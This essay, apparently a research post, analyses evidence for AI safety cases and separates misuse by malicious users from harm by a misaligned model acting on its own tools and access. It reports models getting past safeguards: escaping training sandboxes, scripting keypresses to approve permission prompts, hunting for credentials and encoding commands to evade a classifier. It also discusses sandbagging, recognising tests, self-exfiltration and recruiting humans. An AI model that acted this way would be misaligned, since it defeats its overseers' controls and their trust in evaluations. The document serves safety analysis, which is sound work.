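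The table adds two other arrangements. It assumes that attackers want only answers from the model, so that disconnecting its tools doesn't hinder them.

| Arrangement | Expected successes by attackers | Expected successes by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Public access, adequate affordances in 10% of runs | 1 | 0.1 |
| Trusted staff, adequate affordances in all runs | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Public access, adequate affordances in 1% of runs | 1 | 0.01 |
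| Trusted staff, adequate affordances in 10% of runs | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the developer moves from the first arrangement to the second, the expected number of disasters falls by 90%, from 1.1 to 0.11. The model now accounts for about 91% of the remaining expected disasters, so making the developer's vetting another hundred times better would only reduce the total to 0.1001.

Trusted staff may well watch the model more carefully than the public does, so more of its attempts would fail. But they might also give it longer and harder tasks, which would make attempts more common. To settle this, the developer would need evidence about supervision and about the model's behaviour, which records of background checks don't provide.

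### Testing people and inspecting systems

The 5% in the example is a fact about people. To estimate it, a developer has to extrapolate from the effort and skill of a red team of perhaps a few dozen people to those of a large number of strangers.

The 10% is mostly a fact about computers, and an engineer can establish it by inspection. Checking whether a program in the sandbox can reach an outside address, or whether a token allows changes to the live code, often takes minutes and doesn't require recruiting anyone. The difficulty is checking the right system, which in Anthropic's tests meant the running environment and not its design.

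Sampling matters here too if the environments vary. If a developer builds every sandbox from one template and nobody changes them afterwards, checking the template is enough. If each team sets up its own, the developer has to check a fair number of them, and a survey of the teams may miss the riskiest sandbox if the team that runs it doesn't reply.

Inspecting a barrier is also not enough when its strength depends on the model's skill, as a sandbox's does. Control evaluations can test such barriers. Delaney and colleagues suggest giving models harmful objectives, or deliberately training misaligned ones, and testing whether the protections stop them. OpenAI suggests having human red-teamers pretend to be the agent. Because the tester supplies the motive, these tests show what an agent could do if it tried.

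A red-teamer imitating a malicious customer should start with an ordinary account, while one imitating a misaligned agent should start with the agent's tools, credentials and position inside the network. A model that fails to break in from outside might still succeed from a server it already runs on. Delaney and colleagues therefore specify that security tests should give the model the same access it has in real use.

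Monitoring also needs to be tested on the agent's actions rather than on customers' requests. To show that monitors can catch a harmful agent, a developer needs to know what fraction of known bad actions they flag and how often they raise false alarms. A good record of catching suspicious customer requests doesn't establish this, because a misaligned agent could do something harmful while carrying out an innocent request.

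### One model, many copies

A model's users want different things. Most have no interest in causing a disaster, and if one turns out to be a terrorist, we learn very little about the others. But copies of a model share the same weights, so if one copy would sabotage a certain kind of project, other copies in the same situation probably would too.

Suppose there are 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

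$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

If instead there is a single 1% chance that the model has a dangerous disposition that every copy would act on, the probability of at least one failure is only 1%, but any failure would involve all 100 agents. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

When agents fail independently, the developer usually gets some warning, because it sees one agent misbehave and may be able to investigate and fix the problem before many others do the same. A shared failure could appear in all the agents at once, after a long, clean record. It could also defeat safeguards in which one copy of the model checks another, since the checker may have the same disposition as the agent it checks.

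In the invented example, the 0.1 expected successes could reflect two quite different risks. If the runs succeed or fail independently, there is about a 9.5% chance of at least one success in a year. If they all succeed or fail together, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all 100,000 well-connected runs do harm.

Real copies and attackers fall between these extremes. Copies have the same weights but receive different instructions and see different files, and the software picks their words partly at random. They can also influence one another, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did through their message board. Attackers aren't completely independent either, because one published jailbreak can help thousands of them. Still, a million runs of one model are not a million separate tests of its dispositions. If a disposition appears only when an agent discovers, say, that a project will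 replace it, a developer won't learn about it by repeating an unrelated test. The developer would learn more by testing a wider range of situations.

### When the model may recognise a test

The one-in-a-million figure would be extremely hard to establish even without this problem. If a model has a chance $p$ of making a harmful attempt in each independent trial, the probability that it makes none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after $n$ trials without a harmful attempt, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. A developer would need about 3,000 such trials to support a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about three million to support a claim that it is below one in a million.

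This rule assumes that the model behaves the same way in trials as in real use. Suppose, for example, that in 96% of trials a model considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may consider that it is being tested without being sure of it, and even a model that is sure might behave no differently. So we can't conclude that the tests miss 96% of misbehaviour. But suppose, pessimistically, that the model always behaves well when it suspects a test and never suspects one during real work. Then only 120 of the 3,000 clean trials would be evidence about real work, and the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. Even this assumes that the 120 are typical of real work, but they may just be the dullest scenarios, which gave the model no reason to suspect a test.

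If the model also suspected a test during most of its real work, the two settings would again be similar and the original inference would be stronger. A developer therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test in each setting, and whether the suspicion changes what it does.

Apollo Research reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo said the model recognised evaluations so often that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way. GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading over time. This may be right, but similar scores could come from either a model that has become worse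 and hides it or one that hasn't changed.

Human red-teamers also know that they are in a test, but this weakens the evidence much less. Their employer pays them to break the safeguards, so their failure is evidence that the safeguards are hard to break. An alignment test is meant to detect restraint, which is weak evidence of alignment if the model may be holding back because it suspects that someone is watching.

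The same difficulty affects canary evaluations, which only work if the model really tries to beat the weakened controls. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Transformer reports that OpenAI admitted in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it would probably fail to catch the model if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Developers can partly avoid this problem by using human testers or by training a model to attack the controls. Simple inspections avoid it altogether.

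In the longer-term plan they sketch, Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to eventually become the most important, because very capable and widely connected models may have both the means and the opportunity to do harm. That is a problem because the evidence about motive comes largely from tests of behaviour, which become less informative as models get better at recognising them.

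### How each kind of evidence ages

Evidence about users goes out of date as people learn. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of what people can get out of a model as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to prompt it and building better software around it. A new model also makes old tests less reliable, even if the filters stay the same. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found jailbreak resistance had regressed in the GPT-6.2 models and adjusted where the models refuse high-risk requests, which only partly solved the problem.

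Another company's actions can also change the value of restricting users. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, attackers can switch to it. The first company's safeguards work as well as before but prevent less harm. Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements in such a case if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. This reasoning applies to restrictions on malicious users, who can choose another model. The framework doesn't distinguish these restrictions from the sandbox around OpenAI's own agents, but a rival's release gives no reason to loosen that sandbox, since the rival's model isn't running on OpenAI's servers.

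Evidence about affordances goes out of date when somebody changes the system, and a change can take only a few minutes. If an engineer adds a tool, leaves a password in a file or connects two networks, last month's inspection no longer describes what the agent can reach. A more skilled model can also make the inspection obsolete, even if nobody changes the system.

Delaney and colleagues suggest reports at least every three months, and a full update within 14 days if something significantly undermines the previous safety case. They recognise that many small changes can add up, but say that a minor change alone, such as a single new tool, need not bring an already assessed system back into scope. This is sensible if the tool is a calculator but rather lax if it is an email account or a command line. Sharkey and colleagues' older recommendation that auditors examine any proposed change to affordances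 seems safer, though a developer would need to automate much of the checking to keep up. OpenAI is investing in similar automation, using its models to continuously test the boundaries of its research systems against simulated attacks.

A monitoring report can likewise mislead if its coverage is narrower than readers assume. Before the summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. A developer may therefore be tempted to save money by reducing coverage, and its old detection rate would not apply to the runs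 it stopped monitoring.

### Evidence that carries over

Some evidence is relevant to both claims. Strong protection of a model's weights makes it harder for people to steal them and for the model to copy itself out. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, explicitly includes self-exfiltration and sabotage by models among insider threats. OpenAI lists encryption, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs among its protections. Requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights can stop a thief with a stolen password, a disloyal employee, and an agent that has gained control of an employee's account.

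But a developer still has to test the protection from each starting point. Encrypting stored weights helps against someone who steals a disk, but much less against an agent that controls the servers running the model, because those servers have to decrypt the weights to use them.

Logging also helps with both. Investigators can use one complete record to trace a malicious customer's requests and to reconstruct what an agent did, though they will search it for different things. The record has to include the agent's actions as well as the conversation. It must also be stored where the agent can't alter it, a precaution that is rarely needed with a customer in a chat window. In Appendix C, OpenAI suggests logging agents' actions in a database that nobody can edit.

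OpenAI also thinks that two of its defences against malicious users, robustness to jailbreaks and monitoring of use, can help against a misaligned model, because they limit what the model can do with its own capabilities or another model's. This is plausible when an agent asks a separate model to write an attack and the request is refused or filtered. It is less convincing if that model is a copy of the agent, because the copy may share the agent's flaws. OpenAI does not list its third defence, giving access only to trustworthy people, as one that also helps against a misaligned model, and the invented example suggests that leaving it out is correct.

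Reducing the number of runs can also help if the affordances stay fixed. In the last row of the table, the developer restricts the model to trusted staff without connecting it to anything more, so the expected number of successes by the model falls from 0.1 to 0.01. To claim this benefit, the developer needs usage figures and an inventory of affordances from before and after the change.

The benefit of fewer runs also depends on how far the copies share their dispositions. If each run has its own small chance of going wrong, a tenfold cut in the number of runs could, for example, reduce the chance that at least one does from about 9.5% to about 1%. If the copies all go wrong together or not at all, the same cut leaves the chance of a disaster unchanged and only reduces the number of agents taking part. That could greatly limit the damage if each agent can do only a little harm, but it would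 hardly matter if the harm were the escape of the model's weights, since one successful copy would be enough.

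## Arguments that confuse the two opportunities

When a developer lists all its tests, it is fairly easy to notice that one of them supports the wrong claim. The mistake is harder to see in a one-line argument, because a single word such as "contained" or "released" can stand for either claim. Each of the five arguments below has a premise that may well be true and a step that few people would accept if it were spelled out. The arguments are general patterns rather than quotations, and the developers and researchers who come closest to making them usually add a qualification that makes a large difference.

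### "Only vetted users have the model, so it is contained"

Suppose a developer gives a model only to organisations it has checked, and concludes that the model is contained. If the checks work, the model is contained in the sense that few would-be attackers can use it. But the word also suggests a sandbox, so a listener may conclude that the model can't do serious damage. That conclusion assumes that a model does serious damage only when someone with bad intentions directs it.

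Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of that assumption. In testing, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic feared that broad access would help attackers do the same, so in April 2026 it released the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. The programme's web page, *Project Glasswing*, lists Amazon Web Services, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the partners, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

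On the same day, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update*, which focuses on what the model might do of its own accord inside the company and leaves out intentional misuse. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview heavily as an autonomous agent, sometimes with little human interaction. Although the model had no permission to manage access controls, Anthropic concluded that it had "the opportunity to perform most of the actions" in the update's risk pathways, and that limited affordances alone could not rule out any of them. Restricting the release did not reduce this opportunity, because the users were Anthropic's own employees.

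Anthropic still rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. But the rating did not depend on containment. For one of the pathways, a long-lasting rogue deployment inside the company, Anthropic counted both its monitoring and its tracking of computer use as only weak protection. The one factor it rated as moderate was that the model probably wouldn't use such a deployment to cause harm, which is a claim about motive.

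Anthropic does draw one conclusion about misalignment from the limited release. Its February report included pathways through other AI developers and major governments, but the April update drops pathways that depend on outside use because so few outsiders had the model. This is partly right, since a model can't mislead a ministry that doesn't use it. But the number of organisations using the model is a poor measure of what it can act on inside them. The partners maintain software that billions of people depend on, and some of them, including Google, develop AI themselves. In the system card, Anthropic urged partners not to use the model where its reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm. It would not have needed to give that advice if vetting the partners had contained the model.

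The premise about people also turned out to be partly false. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group on a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address and gained access on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the guess drew on an earlier leak about the company's practices. The group had reportedly used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks. This may be the breach that Anthropic described in August, in which contractors obtained an API key. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, but an attacker could use the model to help hack somebody else without touching those systems.

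On a more generous reading, the argument is that vetted users supervise the model better. A bank's security team that reads every proposed change gives an agent less opportunity to misbehave than a hobbyist who lets it run overnight. In that case it is the supervision that limits the model, and the developer has to produce evidence of it. A valid argument would need two premises. The first is that every organisation that has the model, including the developer, runs it only in conditions where it cannot carry out a certain act. The second is that nobody else has the model. It would follow that the model cannot carry out that act anywhere. Vetting helps to establish the second premise, but most of the work of establishing the first remains to be done.

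### "The model is unreleased, so the risk has not begun"

The public gets its first opportunity to misuse a model on the day the developer releases it. The mistake in this argument is to treat that day as the first opportunity for anyone, including the model itself, to cause harm. The word "deployment" makes the mistake easier, because people use it both for offering a model to customers and for putting it to work.

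Delaney and colleagues cite a 2025 METR essay by Lawrence Chan whose title contradicts the conclusion, *AI Models Can Be Dangerous before Public Deployment*. Their own first reason is access, since an internal model may work on training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls and the company's private code. It is also often more capable than anything the public can use, and outsiders have had little chance to examine it. Internal use can last a long time, and Delaney and colleagues put it at roughly six months for GPT-4.

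For Mythos Preview, the period was about six weeks. Anthropic describes the stages in enough detail to set the people who could use the model beside the things it could act on:

| Stage | Who could use the model | What it could act on |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Its developers | Training sandboxes and, occasionally, the internet |
| 24-hour review | A small testing group | Test environments, but not the company's everyday agent tools |
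| Internal use, from 24 February | Anthropic's staff, and later a few partners in a pilot | Internal code and systems |
| Limited release, from 7 April | Staff and the Glasswing partners | Those systems, plus whatever partners connected it to |

The model's opportunities began during training and increased most sharply on 24 February, when almost nobody outside the company had heard of it. In training, it tried to get round its network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, using the connection to download data that let it shortcut its task. Even at that low success rate, 300,000 episodes would include about 30 successes.

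Once staff were using the model, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. Its monitoring also picked up many smaller attempts to get around restrictions. In one case, an early version was not allowed to run an agent that skipped permission prompts. It started an agent with ordinary permissions instead, then wrote a script that approved each prompt by simulating a keypress.

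Anthropic introduced the 24-hour review because it was worried that an unreleased model could damage its internal infrastructure. During the review, staff replayed a week of real coding requests, tested whether the model would deliberately underperform, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only during monitored internal use. Anthropic attributes this partly to the difficulty of imitating very long tasks and partly to restricting the model to a few testers, which limited the damage it could do but also meant that they tried it in fewer situations than the whole company would.

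Lawmakers have begun to cover this period. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act contain nearly identical duties. According to Delaney and colleagues, a developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must consider whether its safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model or uses one extensively inside the company. It must report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

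The phrase about circumventing oversight refers to circumvention by the model, so a developer can't satisfy that part of the law by showing that its employees are trustworthy. However, Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer has to describe its practices and follow them, so the laws make internal use harder to ignore but don't guarantee that anyone manages the risk well.

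In the European Union, the release date still matters for risk assessment. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Ziosi and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, developers must run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. They must complete a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market, and again in certain later circumstances. For Mythos Preview, a first full assessment in early April would have come after six weeks of heavy internal use. However, the Code counts the developer's own activity as "use" of a model, so it doesn't entirely exclude internal use.

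Someone who says that the risk has not begun may mean only the risk of misuse by the public. That argument is valid with the added premise that no outsider can reach the model or obtain its weights. A misaligned model does nothing while it sits on a disk, but its opportunities begin when somebody first runs it with something to act on, and the developer has usually done that many times during training.

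### "The model has no tools, so it is harmless"

A model that can only write in a chat window cannot open a network connection or run a program itself, but a user can do these things for it. Suppose a user asks it for a command, runs the command in a terminal, pastes the result back and asks what to do next. After fifty rounds, the two have done roughly what an agent with a command line would have done in a few minutes. The argument is based only on the model's tools, so it leaves out what the user can do on the model's instructions.

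The omission is most serious for harms that require physical work. In its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts substantial time. A person who used this information would supply the laboratory, materials and manual skill, so disconnecting the model's web browser would provide little protection. Anthropic relied on restricting users, through classifiers that block such answers and controls over who can be exempt from them.

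Conversely, a model acting of its own accord can make use of a person who means no harm. Anthropic's list of channels through which a misaligned idea might spread from one copy of Mythos Preview to others included pushing code, sending internal messages, and asking users to post things on social media for it. The model could use this last channel without its own social media account if a user saw no reason to refuse.

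"No tools" also describes a product rather than a model. A company may offer a chatbot without tools and also sell access to the same model through an API that lets customers attach any tools they like. If a safety document describes the model as having no tools, the first question is whether that is true of every copy.

The argument is strongest when it concerns the model's own actions, because a model without tools has to act through people. Clymer and colleagues used a modest form of it to set aside rare misaligned behaviour. This caused no confusion because most of their safety case was about malicious users.

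To make the inference valid for misalignment, a developer needs a premise about the people who read the model's output. For example, it could argue that the model only produces text, that a competent person checks the text before acting on it, and that this person would notice if it led towards the harm. The last claim will often be the weakest, especially if the model knows more about the subject than the person does. For misuse, the developer would have to show that the text itself gives little help or that people who want it for harm can't get it, and facts about the model's tools can't establish either claim.

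### "Comparable models are already public, so this one adds little risk"

This argument concerns marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a given model in the world and the risk without it. Measuring this is sensible because if everyone can already buy matches, one more shop that sells them causes few extra fires.

The reasoning works for a malicious user because the user can choose. Suppose an attacker has a chance $p_{old}$ of succeeding with the best model already available and $p_{new}$ with the new one. If the attacker picks whichever is better, the new model adds

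$$\max(p_{new}, p_{old}) - p_{old}$$

Releasing a new model doesn't increase an attacker's chance of success if it is no more helpful than the old one. If both give the attacker a 2% chance, the chance stays at 2% after the release.

Risks from misaligned models don't replace one another in this way. Suppose four companies each run agents on their own servers, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of a serious failure. The chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.99^4$, or about 3.9%. If a fifth company starts to do the same with a comparable model, the chance rises to about 4.9%. The new agents add almost one percentage point, even though four similar sets of agents already exist, because the existing agents have no access to the fifth company's servers.

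The same thing can happen without a new model. A company might take a chatbot that has been public for a year and give one copy permission to approve changes to its training code. That copy has the same weights as the ones millions of people use, so the permission gives malicious users nothing new. But it gives the model an opportunity that no public copy has ever had.

Delaney and colleagues apply the marginal risk standard both to a model that misbehaves and to an insider who abuses one. By itself, that standard would make it easy to confuse the two opportunities, but they avoid this by counting "expanded access" as part of the added risk. Their definition of internal use also covers a public model that the company has given wider access, greater capability or weaker safety filters.

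This is a good reply, but it has an unstated consequence. A public chatbot has almost no chance of sabotaging code it cannot reach, so almost all the risk from an internal agent is marginal. A developer can therefore point to public models to justify a much lower estimate of insider misuse, but only a slightly lower estimate of misalignment.

The reply also seems to be missing from the part of the guide that a busy team would use most, the decision tree for when a developer should report. Delaney and colleagues count an internal system as in scope if it poses a higher risk than any system the developer has released, and they list three ways this can happen: it may be more capable, have fewer safety and oversight features, or have been through a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. The list leaves out expanded access. The general rule would still cover the chatbot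 that can approve code, but a team that worked through the three examples might easily conclude that it had nothing to report. Adding "can act on more" as a fourth example would mostly fix this.

The EU's Code handles this case better. A developer can save itself some work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Samwald and colleagues require comparable or lower benchmark scores, no materially different risk scenario, and no known difference in affordances or certain other characteristics that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk. Each version of a model counts separately, and a change in tool access makes a new version. A chatbot that gains permission to approve code would therefore need a fresh comparison, even if its weights and benchmark scores are unchanged.

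Marginal reasoning can sometimes apply to a model's opportunity as well. If a hospital is certain to connect some coding agent to its payroll software, and the rival product is just as unreliable, a developer that wins the contract adds little risk. Similarly, a company that replaces an old agent with a new one in the same job can reasonably compare the two. The reasoning in these cases depends on whether something equally risky would otherwise have had the same permissions, not on whether a comparable model exists somewhere.

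Even for misuse, "comparable" has to mean more than equal test scores. A model that requires identity checks is not a substitute for one that anyone can use. Two models with equally strong safeguards also give an attacker two sets of safeguards to probe, and one may have a weakness the other lacks. The argument is valid only if anyone who could misuse the new model can already get equally good help, just as easily, from another model that will remain available. Downloadable weights meet the last condition rather well because their publisher can't recall them, whereas a rival's online service might close.

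The argument has another problem when every developer uses it. If five companies offer equally helpful models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would barely reduce misuse, although withdrawing all five might reduce it a great deal. Anthropic addresses this at the end of its update on Mythos Preview, where it says it believes "very low" describes both the marginal risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers, and the absolute risk, which the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. The claim about absolute risk is harder to defend, but a developer that can defend it doesn't need to use other models as an excuse.

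### "The model refuses harmful requests, so it will not do harm unasked"

A refusal reduces the opportunity of the person who made the request, at least until they find another wording that works. The model's own opportunity is unchanged, because it has the same files, tools and passwords after refusing as before. At most, refusals are evidence about what the model is inclined to do, so this argument draws a conclusion about the model's motive from a limit on the user's opportunity.

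One argument assumes that a model that refuses harmful requests has a general aversion to harm, and would apply it to its own plans. But suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a broken build, and the agent decides that the quickest solution is to borrow a colleague's password. The programmer's request was harmless, so there was nothing for the agent to refuse.

During the 24-hour review, security specialists pressed an early version of Mythos Preview to steal its weights or Anthropic's most important cryptographic keys. It refused, and in one test it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. During ordinary work, however, Anthropic found that the model sometimes searched for Slack or GitHub credentials it had not been given. When the classifier that checked its commands was out of service, it sometimes tried and failed to get past the block by encoding the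 commands. Attempts to get round restrictions occurred in less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, but a perfect score on refusals would not have revealed them.

When Anthropic studied the model's internal activity during unwanted actions, it regularly found patterns associated with rule violation, concealment and security risk, even where the written reasoning contained no clear sign of them. These patterns don't show that the model had anything like a guilty conscience, but they suggest that the information needed to identify the action as a violation was often present and that the model acted anyway. This is some evidence against the view that the model failed to recognise what it was doing as wrong and that better judgement would fix the problem.

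A model can also show restraint without refusing any requests. Developers train "helpful-only" versions of their models, without the usual safeguards, to find out what the models can do. Such a model would be very dangerous if a criminal got hold of it, because it would comply with every request. But it might never do anything beyond what its user asked, in which case it would be fairly safe for a well-intentioned user.

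Refusals are still some evidence of how a model behaves on its own initiative, because the same training may shape both. Anthropic reports that attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as with Claude Opus 4.6, and that deceptive behaviour on the model's own initiative also fell by more than half. The comparison is useful because Anthropic measured the two separately. But when outside evaluators showed the model a made-up history in which it had already begun to sabotage its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue.

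To make a valid argument, a developer would have to test what the model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. The tests should resemble the model's real work in length and access, and should include shortcuts that would finish the task but cause damage. If the model leaves the shortcuts alone, and there is good reason to think it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test, it will probably leave them alone in similar work too. Anthropic has mixed evidence on whether Mythos Preview behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic found signs, in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. It considers this rate low enough that the tests, together with its other evidence, give a reasonably full picture.

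### The EU's list of affordances

A regulator could build the same confusion into its vocabulary. The EU's Code sorts the sources of large-scale risk into three groups: model capabilities, model propensities (what a model tends to do), and "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". The last group has 13 entries, and access to tools does appear beside release strategies and the number of users. The entries concern quite different opportunities:

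| Mainly what the model can act on | Mainly what people can do with the model | Both, or neither in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Access to tools, computing power or physical systems | Release and distribution strategies | Scalability |
| Level of human oversight | Numbers of business users and end-users | Vulnerability to theft or leakage of the model |
| Interactions with other AI systems | How easily attackers can remove the guardrails | Weak infrastructure security |
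| | The balance between attack and defence, including the number and motivation of malicious actors | Vulnerability of the affected environment |
| | Use of the model for unsuitable purposes | Lack of explainability or transparency |

The sorting is approximate, because human oversight can also catch a malicious customer, and people can use a model for an unsuitable purpose without malice. But few people would call terrorists' motivation an affordance of a model.

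Samwald and colleagues don't describe the group that way. Its heading includes "other systemic risk sources", and they explain that it covers the context in which a developer makes the model available. Elsewhere they keep the ideas apart. Developers must choose when to run extra evaluations, and the suggestions list changes in "user access" and changes in "affordances" separately. They also separate the ideas when describing the four risks that every developer must consider. They emphasise lower barriers for malicious actors in the entries on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks, and mention misalignment and power-seeking in the entry on loss of control.

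Developers use the list to help identify risks, and a checklist that puts unlike things side by side does little harm if the alternative is to forget one. The online essay *AI Safety – Analyse Affordances* gives a further reason for grouping broadly. Suppose an AI system has inserted a hidden backdoor into a program. The cause might be a misaligned model, a jailbroken one or an accident, but reviewing the code could catch the backdoor in any of these cases. Studying the route to the harm can therefore be more efficient than studying each possible cause. The essay includes the caveat that concentrating on the causes may work better when there are only a few.

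This broad grouping need not mislead anyone who uses it as a checklist, but it could mislead a developer that measures its progress by counting how many entries improve. If a company withdraws a model from the public and puts it to work on its own servers, the entries for release strategy and number of users improve, and only the entry for access to tools clearly gets worse. By a simple count, the company has reduced its "affordances and other risk sources", although the model can now act on much more. Such a count might mean little, as the earlier example of a model restricted to trusted staff shows.

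The Code's glossary also does not define "affordance", which leaves some room for argument about the "similarly safe or safer" test. If the number of users is an affordance, then offering an old model to ten times as many people could count as a difference in affordances. If it is not, the developer would have to look for that difference under another heading. New tools count as affordances on either reading, but the rest of the text supports the narrower one. Samwald and colleagues define "model elicitation" as technical work to enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, so that developers can measure them fully. An engineer can enhance a model's affordances by giving it better tools, but it would be odd to call signing up more customers technical work on the model.

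A developer could remove most of the ambiguity by noting, beside each entry, which of the four required risks it affects and who would be acting. The note for the number of users might be "chemical and biological weapons: a malicious customer", and the note for access to tools might be "loss of control: the model". Theft of the weights would need at least two notes, because the thief could be a person or the model itself.

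## Cases in which both opportunities are involved

Many harmful acts would need two notes of that kind, because a person and a model each supply something the other lacks, as the thieves and the safecracker did. Real cases divide motive, ability and opportunity differently, and the division affects which safeguards help.

### Spies who delegate

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude to try to hack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which got into a handful of the targets. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, at times carrying out several operations per second.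 People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The motive came from the people. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. Claude supplied most of the ability, although people had built the software that handed out the tasks. They also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

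The attackers also supplied the model's opportunity. Claude could act on other people's networks because the attackers had connected it to hacking tools, most of them standard and freely available. An argument that the agent had few affordances would have failed here, since a malicious customer will connect an agent to whatever the crime requires. Anthropic did control the customer's access, and it spent the next ten days banning accounts as it identified them.

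People chose the targets, even though the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, so the figure doesn't mean that the AI was close to acting of its own accord. The percentage matters because a small group can attack many more targets when each one takes only a few minutes of its time.

### A tool that belonged to the victim

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, partly by using an AI tool that Binance had set up for its own staff.

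The attackers had been preparing since June (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). First they infected the computer of an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they interviewed another engineer for a job at a company that didn't exist, and sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

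People disagree about how much AI mattered. Some security experts think the group may use AI models to research its targets and trick their staff, but nobody has confirmed this (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*).

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, blamed AI more directly. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes him: "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He says the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's, and that no other step required a model.

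Segal is probably right that skilled thieves could have carried out the other steps without a model, but that doesn't show that these thieves did. It is also unclear how much the internal tool contributed. Someone who already controlled an engineer's computer might have reached the two developers without the tool, perhaps more slowly.

The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, gives AI a third, more doubtful role. The AI coding assistant that the engineer was trying to install in June was only the bait, and a tampered copy of an ordinary installation program infected the computer.

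The thieves had the motive and most of the skill, and Binance unintentionally gave them the opportunity. Vetting the tool's users would not have helped, because the engineer whose computer the thieves controlled was a genuine employee. Limiting what the tool could access might well have helped, even though this was misuse and such limits are usually a defence against misalignment. Checking that the right person was at the keyboard, for example by requiring a hardware key for each sensitive request, might also have helped, but that is different from vetting, which checks whether the person is trustworthy.

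Binance seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* reports that the company rebuilt the tool, and describes the company's findings as preliminary. The tool was not alone in having too much access, since the attackers had also found a credential with permission to run new software on Binance's systems. In late November, Binance's co-CEO said that the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would now give people only the information their jobs required, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*. If an internal tool acts with the permissions of whoever is logged in, loosening those permissions also expands what the tool can do. Tightening them again limits what either a hijacker or a misaligned tool could do.

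### A model that recruits a person

Shah and colleagues describe a case that begins with the model's motive, in which a misaligned AI gets a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company. They count this as a combination of misuse and misalignment and expect measures against both to be useful, though they add that some combinations may need their own measures.

Different recruits can supply different things. A criminal outside the company could provide computers to receive the weights, but the model would still need a way to send them. An employee with permission to copy the weights could provide that. The recruit's goal may also differ from the model's. The best explanation of the model's output might be that the model is directed at staying in operation, while the recruit just wants something to sell.

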